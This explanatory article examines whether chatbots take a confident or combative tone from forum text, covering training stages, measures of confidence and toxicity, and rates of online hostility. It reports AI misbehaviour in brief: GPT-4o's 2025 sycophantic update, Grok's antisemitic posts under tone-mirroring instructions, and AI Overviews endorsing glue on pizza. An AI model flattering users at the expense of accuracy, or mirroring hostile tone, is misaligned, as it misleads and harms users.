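# Do chatbots inherit the confident, combative tone of online discussion, and what does human feedback do to it?

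## How a chatbot gets its tone

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Its developer first trains the model on a very large amount of writing, much of it from the web, and then trains it to answer users. The web material includes forums, comment threads and social media, where quarrels are common. Some people think this affects the chatbot's tone, and complain that it sounds like a commenter trying to win an argument.

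People who complain that chatbots inherit a confident, combative tone from online discussion are treating two traits as one. Hostility means insult, contempt, mockery or belittling aimed at a person. Expressed confidence is how certain an answer sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be right. A courteous reply can be badly overconfident, and training can lower hostility while raising confidence. The complaint also rests on the assumption that the tone came from forum text, though it could have entered at several later points.

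This section uses one example throughout. A user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, that everyone knows this, and that nobody should bother correcting him. The wall is not visible from the Moon. All the replies to him quoted here were invented for illustration, and none came from a real model.

### Predicting the next word

Pretraining, the first stage, takes up most of the work. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability, and moves on to the next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent model whose developers published every stage of its training; pretraining alone used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.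 To produce text, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

A model with only this kind of training, called a base model, has no fixed tone. It can write in many registers (styles of language that go with a setting, such as a forum quarrel or a textbook), and the text so far determines which one it uses. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that to predict how a forum discussion continues, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals, personalities and writing styles. They liken the base model to an author with a large cast of characters.

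This is why a base model continues a quarrel in the same tone: a gracious post is unlikely to follow four angry ones. If the Great Wall message came at the end of such a thread, a base model might reply (invented example): "lol name ONE astronaut who saw it. You got this off a cereal box." Under the heading "Common misconceptions" in a textbook-style page, the same claim would more likely lead to a calm paragraph about the width of the wall. The base model might also not reply at all and carry on in the user's voice, with more complaints about people who correct him. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that set the pattern for modern chatbots, started from the observation that predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

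Some of the gap closes without further training. Marks and colleagues point out that a developer can lay out the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the base model then predicts what such an assistant would write next. They cite an early experiment that put fourteen example conversations before the user's question.

Base models now also see plenty of assistant-like prose before the later stages of training. Olmo 3, for example, went through a second, shorter phase of prediction training on 100 billion tokens, in which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for those stages. Anyone who compares such a base model with the finished chatbot will therefore probably underestimate how much the later training changed its tone.

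### Example answers

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model, which answers users as an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns by predicting text, but the text is now conversations with good answers. For InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022, a team of 40 contractors wrote the answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", so a chatbot may now get some of its manner from earlier chatbots.

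After this step, the reply to the Great Wall user might be (an invented example): "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon with the naked eye. It is very long, but far too narrow to see at that distance." The jeering is gone, but the reply still sounds certain, which happens to be justified in this case.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared saved versions of two openly documented model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of post-training. Many of the differences between the families in stock openings, stock closings and layout became pronounced during training on example answers. Later stages widened some of these differences, such as the use of headers, and narrowed others, such as the density of lists. The content of the answers converged. On a standard measure of difference in meaning, the distance between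 the families fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after preference training. The study covers only two training pipelines and did not score insults or certainty, so it supports a claim about conventions of presentation but does not show where a confident or combative tone comes from.

According to a popular view described in Laubrock (2026), *Represented but misread*, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style in which to respond. If that is right, we should expect post-training to change a model's tone. Laubrock's own experiments support the view only in part. He asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and found that post-training left the relevant information inside the models largely in place but on average made their answers worse. Adding just 2,000 labelled judgments to the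 fine-tuning data improved the answers on some kinds of text and worsened them on another. These judgments were about authorship rather than tone, but the results are a reason not to assume that a few thousand examples can have only superficial effects.

### Human choices and the reward model

Choosing the better of two answers takes a contractor much less time than writing an example answer, and people can often recognise a good answer that they would struggle to write. The next stage of training therefore uses comparisons. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which training pushes higher for answers people would prefer.

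Next, in the reinforcement learning stage, the chat model writes answers to a further set of prompts, about 31,000 in this case, with no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers can repeat the process with new comparisons. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

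RLHF can change a chatbot's tone without anyone writing a rule about it. Suppose labellers see two correct replies to the Great Wall user, one flat and one that opens (invented): "That's a really common belief, and it's easy to see where it comes from! In fact, though, the wall is too narrow to see from the Moon." If they usually pick the second, the reward model will score that sort of opening higher and the chat model will use it more often. But if labellers, or users whose clicks are used in place of labels, usually reward agreement, the model may learn to give replies that are free of hostility but certain and false (also invented): "You're absolutely right, and it's a remarkable testament to the wall's scale." This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

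OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025. Its reinforcement learning normally combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company withdrew the update within days.

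Human feedback doesn't always push a chatbot towards bold assertion. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining faults, along with failures to notice a false premise. The second fault is the one that would matter to the Great Wall user. They also noted that the method trains the model to follow the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than human values at large.

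Preference training can visibly change how a model answers. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert asked two versions of the same Tülu 3 model what RLHF is. The version trained only on example answers wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The version with preference training gave similar information in a much longer answer, with a numbered list with bold labels followed by sections on applications and challenges. Lambert's explanation is that people judging answers quickly tend to find longer ones more thorough and even more trustworthy. One prompt doesn't prove much, but the second style will be familiar to chatbot users.

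That model's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Olmo 3's developers also used DPO, then added reinforcement learning with rewards for results that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right. A correct sum gets the same score whether the prose around it is polite or rude. These later stages are short compared with pretraining. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of base training and about nine of post-training.

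### Writing down a character

Labellers' tastes give only crude control over a chatbot's personality, and developers increasingly describe the personality they want and train towards it. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert stresses that this involves no new algorithms. Developers use ordinary post-training to shape the model's manner, even removing stock phrases like "Certainly" from the training data. Anthropic made character training an explicit part of its process with Claude 3 in 2024. In an account Lambert quotes, Anthropic's Amanda Askell says that researchers wrote down a trait, and the model then made up user messages relevant to it, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. Those rankings replaced human choices.

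Developers use the written description in different ways. Anthropic's original "constitution" of 2022 was a list of principles that the model used during training to criticise and revise its own answers. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the trained model should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the default tone and style can shift with the context without anybody asking, whereas truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to an explicit instruction. So the model may answer the Great Wall user's irritable message more bluntly, but it shouldn't tell him that the wall is visible. If a user asks for a roasting, the model should generally provide one, despite a default against abuse. OpenAI concedes that its released models don't fully match the Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach the wrong thing.

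Character training can produce mockery as readily as warmth, so a chatbot may sneer simply because its developer wanted it to. Lambert and colleagues trained versions of one small chat model towards different personas, or consistent characters, and asked each version where to buy steroids. All of them declined, but the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, while the sarcastic one said the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

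The manners a chatbot draws on still come from pretraining. Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and empathetic, but reports that human-like behaviour in general appears to be the default, not something developers must instil. On that account, training a model towards a written character selects and refines manners it has already learned from many sorts of people.

### What acts after training

A finished chat model still predicts text from the text before it, so that earlier text can alter its tone. Some of it is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's message, usually out of sight. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". A statement from Grok's account, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, described experiments to find which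 instructions were responsible. One told the chatbot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the response, which led to hateful replies in hateful threads.

This is tone mirroring, in which a model answers in the tone of the text it has just been shown. The user's own message can also trigger it, but the Grok instruction made this tendency a requirement. If the Great Wall user had posted his challenge under that instruction, he might have got a reply like this invented one: "Everyone knows it? Everyone you know, maybe." xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. That explanation is partly right, but it was also convenient for xAI, and a prompt can only bring out what a model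 is already able to write. Companies can also use the system prompt to correct a model's tone. During the sycophancy trouble of April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the damage, before it had restored the older model.

The other late influence is retrieval. Many chatbots and search tools fetch web pages and give them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. In May 2024, Google's new search summaries, AI Overviews, suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to an 11-year-old comment by the user Fucksmith on the forum site Reddit. Fortune (2024) likewise took the source to be a joke.

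Retrieval from search is enough to explain the glue advice. Google wrote in *AI Overviews* that the summaries do not simply draw on training data. The model works with the search ranking systems and should show only information that top web results support, but some of those results were "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". The comment had been public for 11 years, so it may also have been in the training data. 404 Media's account suggests training as the cause, since it treated the episode as proof that random forum posts were poisoning Google's AI and linked it to the company's deal to pay for Reddit's data. But a chatbot can repeat forum material it has only retrieved, and can do so in a different tone. The glue advice was confident and wrong, but it read like a helpful cookbook and was not hostile.

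Google's listed fixes mostly changed what the system would show and when: less satire and humour, less user-generated content where it might mislead, and no summary for some nonsensical queries. The list did not include retraining the model. On June 12, nearly three weeks after Fortune's first report, Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, still described the glue recommendation as persistent.

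## What confident and combative tone are, and how each is measured

We need two scales to describe the tone of a reply like Google's glue advice. One measures expressed confidence, from tentative to certain. The other runs from cooperative to combative, and a reply is combative when it is written as if the exchange were a contest to be won. Combative replies are often openly hostile, but people can also fight for the last word without insulting anybody.

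A reply can be combative or not at any level of confidence. Here are four invented replies to the question "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?"

| | Not combative | Combative |
|---|---|---|
| **Sounds certain** | "No. The wall is far too narrow to see from that distance." | "No, and you'd know that if you had ever bothered to check." |
| **Sounds doubtful** | "Probably not, though I'm not sure how wide the wall is." | "I doubt it, but perhaps you'd like to tell us about your magic eyes." |

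Confidence and combativeness can also move in opposite directions. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, had groups of language models discuss how to label the theme of an online comment. Over successive rounds, every model's wording became more confident, while toxicity scores (an automatic classifier's estimate that a text is rude, insulting or abusive) generally fell. A single "tone" score combining the two would have hidden this pattern. Both measures are rough, however. The comments also came from a dataset built for toxicity research, so the early toxicity scores may partly reflect models repeating language from the comments.

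### What counts as combative

Disagreement alone does not make a comment combative. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020), crowdworkers marked some 44,000 comments from the opinion pages of the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, as healthy or unhealthy, and separately as hostile, antagonistic, dismissive, condescending, sarcastic or unfairly generalising. Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues give an example from each group in *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (2021). One of the healthy comments begins "We are seeing fascist tendencies and behaviours in our government", which is harsh criticism but doesn't attack another commenter. A dismissive one reads "You are certifiably a nut job with that comment", and offers no argument. People can even be hostile while agreeing, as in the invented comment "Right, and only an idiot would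 think otherwise".

Blunt writing leaves out softening words. "No. Too narrow." is blunt but not combative, because the speaker isn't trying to beat anyone. Sarcasm is saying something other than what the words literally mean. It can be affectionate or aimed at the speaker, and it becomes combative when the speaker uses it to get the better of the other person.

Condescension is harder to classify. It belittles people, so it is hostile even when every word is polite, but a condescending speaker may not be competing, because he assumes he has already won. In the newspaper comments, 2,434 were labeled condescending and 1,130 hostile, and users complained of condescension in some assistants of 2026. A refusal such as "I won't write that" isn't hostile, because it declines a task without belittling the user, though a lecture about the user's motives that follows it may be.

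### What expressed confidence leaves out

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored the wording of models that write out their reasoning at length before answering, from 0 (hesitant) to 1 (decisive). A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 76% of a set of legal questions correctly and 6% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The wording of its reasoning scored 0.67 on the legal questions and 0.68 on the exam, so a reader could not have told from the tone which set the model was failing.

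The wording also doesn't reliably show the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. Researchers have to estimate this, for instance from the probabilities the model gives to the words it writes, or by asking a question many times and checking whether the answers agree. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and give an uncertainty score. The correlation between the adjusted score and the assertiveness of the explanation was only 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

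In a second test, the correlation was about 0.05. But for that test the researchers had also written a milder and a stronger version of each explanation, which alone would weaken any correlation, so the 0.3 is the better estimate.

Training can change how confident a model sounds while barely changing an estimate of its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a version trained further on written-out reasoning. The second version hesitated and corrected itself more. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one estimate of internal confidence went from 0.91 to 0.93. Across the study, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with a confidence measure based on word probabilities, but only 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling, so any claim that a model "sounds surer than it is" depends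 on how the researchers measured internal confidence.

Willingness to guess is about whether a chatbot answers at all, which is separate from how confident it sounds. A chatbot may guess at everything in very tentative language, or it may decline to answer in a tone of certainty, as in "There isn't enough information to say." Gani and colleagues applied this distinction when they instructed an AI model to score wording, giving the top score of 1.0 to both "The answer is 100" and "not enough information". That is a defensible way to score assertiveness, but the score does not measure how often a chatbot makes bold guesses.

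### Hard cases

Suppose a chatbot answers the Great Wall question with "Yes, you can see it on a clear night. Lovely question!" This reply expresses high confidence and has no combative tone, and its error is one of accuracy. The reply "No, you clown, it's far too narrow" is correct but hostile, and an evaluation that rewards only correct answers would not penalize the insult.

A hedged insult, such as "I could be wrong, but this may be a bit beyond you," is harder to classify. The reply is hostile, and it expresses doubt only about the insult. It doesn't answer the question about the wall, so its expressed confidence on that question is undefined. A program that counts hedges would still record the reply as modest and uncertain. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting toxic French text, has one category for hateful content in a polite or seemingly kind form and another for apparently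 neutral remarks that convey condescension.

A rater or classifier needs to see the user's message to judge whether a reply such as "Take a breath" is kind or belittling. The phrase contains no rude words. It is kind to a user who has described a panic attack, but it implies that a user who calmly asked about the Great Wall is hysterical.

Finally, suppose a user asks whether a wall is visible, requests the answer in the voice of a sarcastic tour guide, and gets "Oh, absolutely, it's just behind the gift shop." The user asked for the mockery, so it is poor evidence that the chatbot is combative by default. A sensible evaluator would record both the sarcastic wording and the request. If the sarcasm continued after the user had moved on to an unrelated question, it would count as evidence of a combative default. The reply can also distort a measure of confidence, because its literal words assert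 with total certainty that the wall is visible.

### Counting hedges and boosters

The easiest way to measure expressed confidence is to count words and phrases that mark doubt or certainty, which linguists call weakeners and strengtheners. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) describes the main kinds. Hedges such as "I think" and "somewhat" are weakeners. Strengtheners include boosters such as "undoubtedly" and factive verbs, which take the truth of a claim for granted, as in "you'll realise that the wall is too narrow". Phrases that name a source can weaken a claim, as "I heard" usually does, or strengthen it, as "according to NASA" usually does.

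Parfenova and colleagues compiled 65 expressions of certainty and 70 of hedging, and used this formula:

confidence score = (certainty expressions − hedging expressions) ÷ number of tokens

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used much the same idea per 100 words. On their scale, an 80-word explanation with three confident markers and one uncertain one scores (3 − 1) ÷ 80 × 100, or 2.5.

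The main fault is that plain statements, which have neither kind of marker, score zero. "The wall is too narrow to see from the Moon" gets the same score as "Clearly, it might be visible", where the two markers cancel out. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put multiple-choice questions to nine models of 2023 and found that only 5% of answers contained any marker when the prompt didn't ask for one. Multiple choice invites bare answers such as "(A)", so the share in ordinary conversation may well be higher. Readers tend to rely on plain statements about as much as on "I'm certain", so scoring them as neutral understates how confident a chatbot sounds.

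The same words also have other uses. Parfenova and colleagues' certainty list includes "must", which doesn't indicate the speaker's certainty in "you must be 18 to enter". The markers in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) include "I am certain that", "In conclusion" and "Absolutely!", which a chatbot may use only to show that it is happy to help. That study did subtract negated phrases, so that "I am not certain that" would not count as certainty. Results also depend on which text is counted. Parfenova and colleagues left DeepSeek's written-out reasoning in its text, and acknowledge that this may partly explain why it looked like the most hesitant model.

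Word lists work best for comparing similar texts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit, in original and rewritten versions, and compared the models' explanations for the two. The models hedged less and used more certainty markers when a neutral third-person account replaced the narrator's own. A bias in the word list would affect both sets of explanations, so the difference between them is still informative.

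A hedge does not correspond to a fixed level of confidence, even when it is counted correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets and calculated the average internal confidence behind each marker. They counted the absence of a hedge as a marker too, so plain statements were included. For GPT-5, averages from one set of questions differed from the model's internal confidence by 0.11 on further questions of the same sort and by 0.26 on questions of a different sort, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models seemed to rank their markers consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the agreement between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers excluded unhedged sentences. Whether a model hedges is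 therefore more informative than which hedge it uses.

Researchers now often use a language model to rate the wording instead. Ghafouri and colleagues trained one on texts that people had scored for assertiveness, and its error was less than half that of earlier methods. Gani and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.88 on short answers but only 0.63 on longer texts, and chatbots often write long answers.

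The examples that Gani and colleagues gave their judge also show how much assertiveness differs from hostility. An angry comment accusing somebody of living "in a fact-free world" scored 0.78, lower than the plain statement "The answer is 100". An example containing the question "What would it take to change your view?", which could easily be a challenge in a quarrel, scored 0.01.

### Calibration, with a worked example

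Calibration is how closely a chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, says "90% sure" each time, and gets six right. Perfect calibration would mean nine right. Its accuracy is only 60%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

To score a whole test, researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size. This is the expected calibration error:

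ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

If the chatbot also says it is "60% sure" of ten other answers and gets six of them right, the second group has no gap between confidence and accuracy. The error over all twenty answers is then (10/20 × 0.3) + (10/20 × 0), or 0.15.

The formula ignores the direction of the gap, so ten answers at "30% sure" with six right would also give 0.3, even though that chatbot is underconfident. Ten answers are also too few to estimate accuracy precisely. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time in the long run would get six or fewer out of ten right only about 1.3% of the time, so a result of six is unlikely to be just bad luck, but the chatbot's true accuracy could still be well above or below 60%. Finally, a chatbot that says "60% sure" to everything and is right 60% of the time gets a perfect score, but its stated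 confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust.

Most chatbot answers don't include a percentage for confidence. To apply the formula to a phrase like "I'm fairly sure", someone has to assign it a number, and Liu and Cohan's results suggest that no single number will suit every task. The formula also doesn't measure rudeness, so adding an insult to each of the six correct answers would not change the calibration error.

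### Toxicity scores and human raters

Combative tone is usually measured with a toxicity classifier, a program trained on texts that people have labelled. A popular one is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which publishers and platforms use to screen comments. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to use it to repeat an older study's measurements on new models.

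*A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) tested several such classifiers on programmers' messages. Most recognised swear words accurately, but they often misjudged words with a different technical meaning and messages in which programmers called themselves or their own work stupid. Most pairs of tools also disagreed significantly, so a study's result could depend on which tool it used. Dialect can lead to the same kind of mistake, because a classifier that has learned a word as an insult may flag it among speakers who use it as a greeting.

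Contempt is harder for software to detect when it contains no swearing. Gilda and colleagues trained classifiers on the newspaper comments and found that, of the unhealthy types, hostile comments were the easiest to detect and sarcastic ones the hardest. They also used a sentiment program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Condescending comments averaged −0.04, which counts as neutral, and sarcastic ones averaged +0.10, more positive than the healthy comments. These programs are old, but the weakness persists. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared how disabled raters and three classifiers, including Perspective, scored comments prejudiced against disabled people. The classifiers gave an average toxicity score of 2.46, and the raters gave 7.07. Large language models came close to the raters when the prejudice was explicit, but struggled when it was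 implied.

Quotation can cause the opposite error, because a classifier may flag a chatbot for repeating an abusive message even when the chatbot is explaining what is wrong with it. *ToxiFrench* therefore separates quoting with endorsement from quoting without it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which uses language models as toxicity judges, gives them a written policy under which direct quotes for analysis are not inherently toxic. The policy also covers mockery, but only of identity groups, so even an accurate judge would not flag a chatbot under that clause for ridiculing one user who believes a myth about the Great Wall.

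Researchers check all these tools against human ratings, which vary with the rater. For the labels on the newspaper comments, the agreement statistic was between 0.31 and 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. The raters saw each comment without the article or thread, so the context couldn't sway them, but they also couldn't see what the commenter was replying to. Research listed on the Perspective API team's site includes evidence that raters' identity significantly affects how they label comments about identity groups. Ghafouri and colleagues' coders seem to have agreed more on assertiveness, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between each coder's scores and the group's mean. But matching a group average is easier than agreeing on every label, so this doesn't prove that confidence is easier to rate than hostility.

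Combativeness often shows only over several turns, when someone keeps repeating a point, shifts the blame or refuses to concede. *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (2025) summarises how a conversation develops, leaving out the topic and the arguments. Its categories include defensive, dismissive and confrontational tone, as well as persistent disagreement. Few toxicity scores take any of this into account.

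A low toxicity score is decent evidence that a model seldom swears at people or openly abuses them, but it does not show that the model is free of combative tone. Suppose a chatbot tells the Great Wall user, "You've now changed the subject twice. Name one astronaut who saw it, or concede the point." A classifier would probably give this reply a low toxicity score because it contains no insult, slur or swear word, even though it is plainly an attempt to win the argument.

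## The argument for inheritance, and what web discussion is like

The claim that chatbots inherit their tone from online discussion depends on four premises:

1. Web discussion is confident and combative.
2. It is a substantial part of what models read.
3. Models reproduce the tone of what they read.
4. Later tuning leaves that tone in place.

All four premises have to hold for the same trait. Hostile but hesitant forum posts, for example, wouldn't explain why a chatbot is overconfident. Only experiments can settle whether models copy tone and whether tuning removes it. The other two premises are about the web and the training data, so people can check them without running a model.

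In *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, a 2026 essay on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that models learn from writing and scripted speech and have little access to ordinary conversation. He says people are more vicious online than face to face, and that a flame war stays on the web for good while the spoken reconciliation afterwards goes unrecorded, so models "see humankind at our cruelest". He also complains of the "hyperconfident tone" of AI writing.

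But Schneier accepts only part of the argument. He writes that chatbots' responses "do not imitate our online aggression", though he thinks that aggression still shapes them through their "rigid efforts to avoid it". He describes chatbots as sycophantic, which is nearly the opposite of combative, and he doesn't trace their confidence to forums in particular. He gives no figures for how hostile online writing is or how much of it models are trained on.

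### How hostile web discussion is

Several teams have run classifiers over very large numbers of comments. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) covers 18 months of Reddit. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) compares eight platforms, going back to the discussion network Usenet in 1989. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) examines a younger rival to Twitter. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) and *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) both measure toxicity on GitHub, where programmers share and review code.

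| Source | Text | Classifier and threshold | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Reddit comments, 2020–21 | Perspective "severe toxicity", above 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Avalle and colleagues | Reddit comments on five topics | Perspective "toxicity", above 0.6 | 1% (science) to 9% (news) |
| Nogara and colleagues | Bluesky posts, early 2024 | Detoxify, 0.5 | 0% to 3.7% for the median user, depending on the community |
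| *The Landscape of Toxicity* | GitHub comments on proposed code changes | ToxiCR, 0.5 or above | 0.74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GitHub conversations, January 2024 to January 2025 | Yes-or-no label from a small language model, partly checked by people | 0.76% |

Even the highest Reddit figure is about one comment in eleven. The typical comment on these sites is not hostile, at least in any way a classifier can detect.

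The share of Reddit comments classified as toxic depends heavily on the threshold. Kumar and colleagues counted only comments by people who had at some point posted something that scored above 0.9. With that restriction, 0.09% of Reddit comments would have been classified as toxic at a threshold of 0.9, and 3.9% at 0.5. The lower threshold also produces more false positives. When the researchers read samples of these comments, they agreed with the classifier 72% of the time at 0.8 and 56% at 0.5.

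The Bluesky figures describe the median user in each of the five largest communities, so they don't give a rate for the whole site. The two communities with a median of zero write mainly in Japanese or German, which Detoxify doesn't support. The three English-speaking communities had medians of 1.0%, 3.5% and 3.7%.

Not all toxic comments attack someone in the conversation. Kumar and colleagues read 500 of the toxic Reddit comments and found that 63% were insults, but 55% were aimed at a group or a public figure rather than another commenter. So on their strict measure, only about 0.4% of Reddit comments attacked someone taking part, the behaviour people complain about in chatbots. On GitHub, the raters for *The Landscape of Toxicity* classed 49 of 532 toxic comments as anger at software or other objects.

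These rates probably understate combativeness, because it often contains no insult. Rahman and colleagues report that toxicity on GitHub is often dismissive language or condescending code reviews. They tested a model with 120 billion parameters on 898 human-labelled conversations. It labelled every harmless one correctly but missed half of the 202 toxic ones. Their own, smaller model also erred mostly by missing toxicity. Human reviewers changed 169 of its labels, 155 of them from harmless to toxic.

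Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has examples of the milder kind. In *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue*, Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2026) studied 311,073 comments that had disappeared from the site. Moderators had judged 35% of them rude or offensive and another 9% unfriendly, including one that told a user "You should do your homework yourself". The researchers sorted 6,879 unfriendly comments by target and found that 89% were aimed at an individual. These are shares of deleted comments, so they don't show how common rudeness was on the site. But the deletions show that moderation can make a site's text politer than its users were, since a crawler that visits afterwards won't collect the deleted comments.

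### Who writes the hostile comments

Kumar and colleagues found that 3.1% of Reddit accounts posted all the toxic comments, but most of the abuse didn't come from dedicated trolls. Accounts that posted only a handful of toxic comments produced 71% of them. The 3.1% also wrote a third of all comments on Reddit, and fewer than 3% of their comments were toxic. With a looser threshold, Avalle and colleagues found that most active users had written at least one toxic comment.

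Researchers disagree about whether heavy users are more toxic. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, analysed nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. They found that the most active users were, as a group, the most toxic on Reddit, while the least active were the most toxic on Wikipedia. Kumar and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation on Reddit between how much an account posted and how toxic it was.

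Toxicity differs more between communities than between platforms. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, used a language model, checked against human labels, to classify posts in 25 Reddit communities. In communities about the dispute over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. The study covered only the posts that open a discussion, so the comments underneath may differ. Most toxic posts in the general communities attacked AI systems and companies, while 67% of those in the pro-AI communities attacked people who oppose AI. Avalle and colleagues' highest figure, 19%, came from news and politics on Voat, an unmoderated site. On GitHub, gaming projects were seven times as toxic as others. A training set's tone will therefore depend on which communities it draws from, and a single rate for "the internet" is a poor guide to it.

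Readers overestimate how many people post abuse. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, surveyed 1,090 Americans. On average, they guessed that about 41% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, while the measured share was 3.1%. Participants in one of the surveys were good at identifying which sample comments the classifier would flag, so they seem to have understood the definition. But here too, the size of the error depends on the classifier's threshold. When it was lowered from 0.9 to 0.5, the measured share rose to 33.1%, and most of the gap disappeared.

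Participants in the first survey guessed that abusive accounts write 38% of all Reddit content, close to the measured 33%. For a model, the amount of text matters more than the number of people who wrote it. Readers who misjudge how many people are hostile may still be right about how much hostile text there is.

### How sure forum writers sound

Researchers have counted insults online far more often than hedges, so there is little evidence on confidence. *Navigating the Grey Area* includes one useful count, which covers the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, an open training set. Stack Exchange is the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow.

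| Phrases per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("I'm sure", "It must be") | 280 | 104 |
| Doubt ("It could be", "Maybe it's") | 222 | 436 |

People who answered questions used about four phrases expressing doubt for every one expressing certainty, while the people asking for help sounded certain. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the complaint about know-it-all commenters.

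People often use these phrases for other purposes, though. In a sample the researchers read by hand, people asking questions used "I'm sure" 34 times to present themselves as part of the group or to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". People answering used "I think" 25 times to give instructions or corrections politely. Of 100 posts containing "100%", 44 negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three used it to express total confidence.

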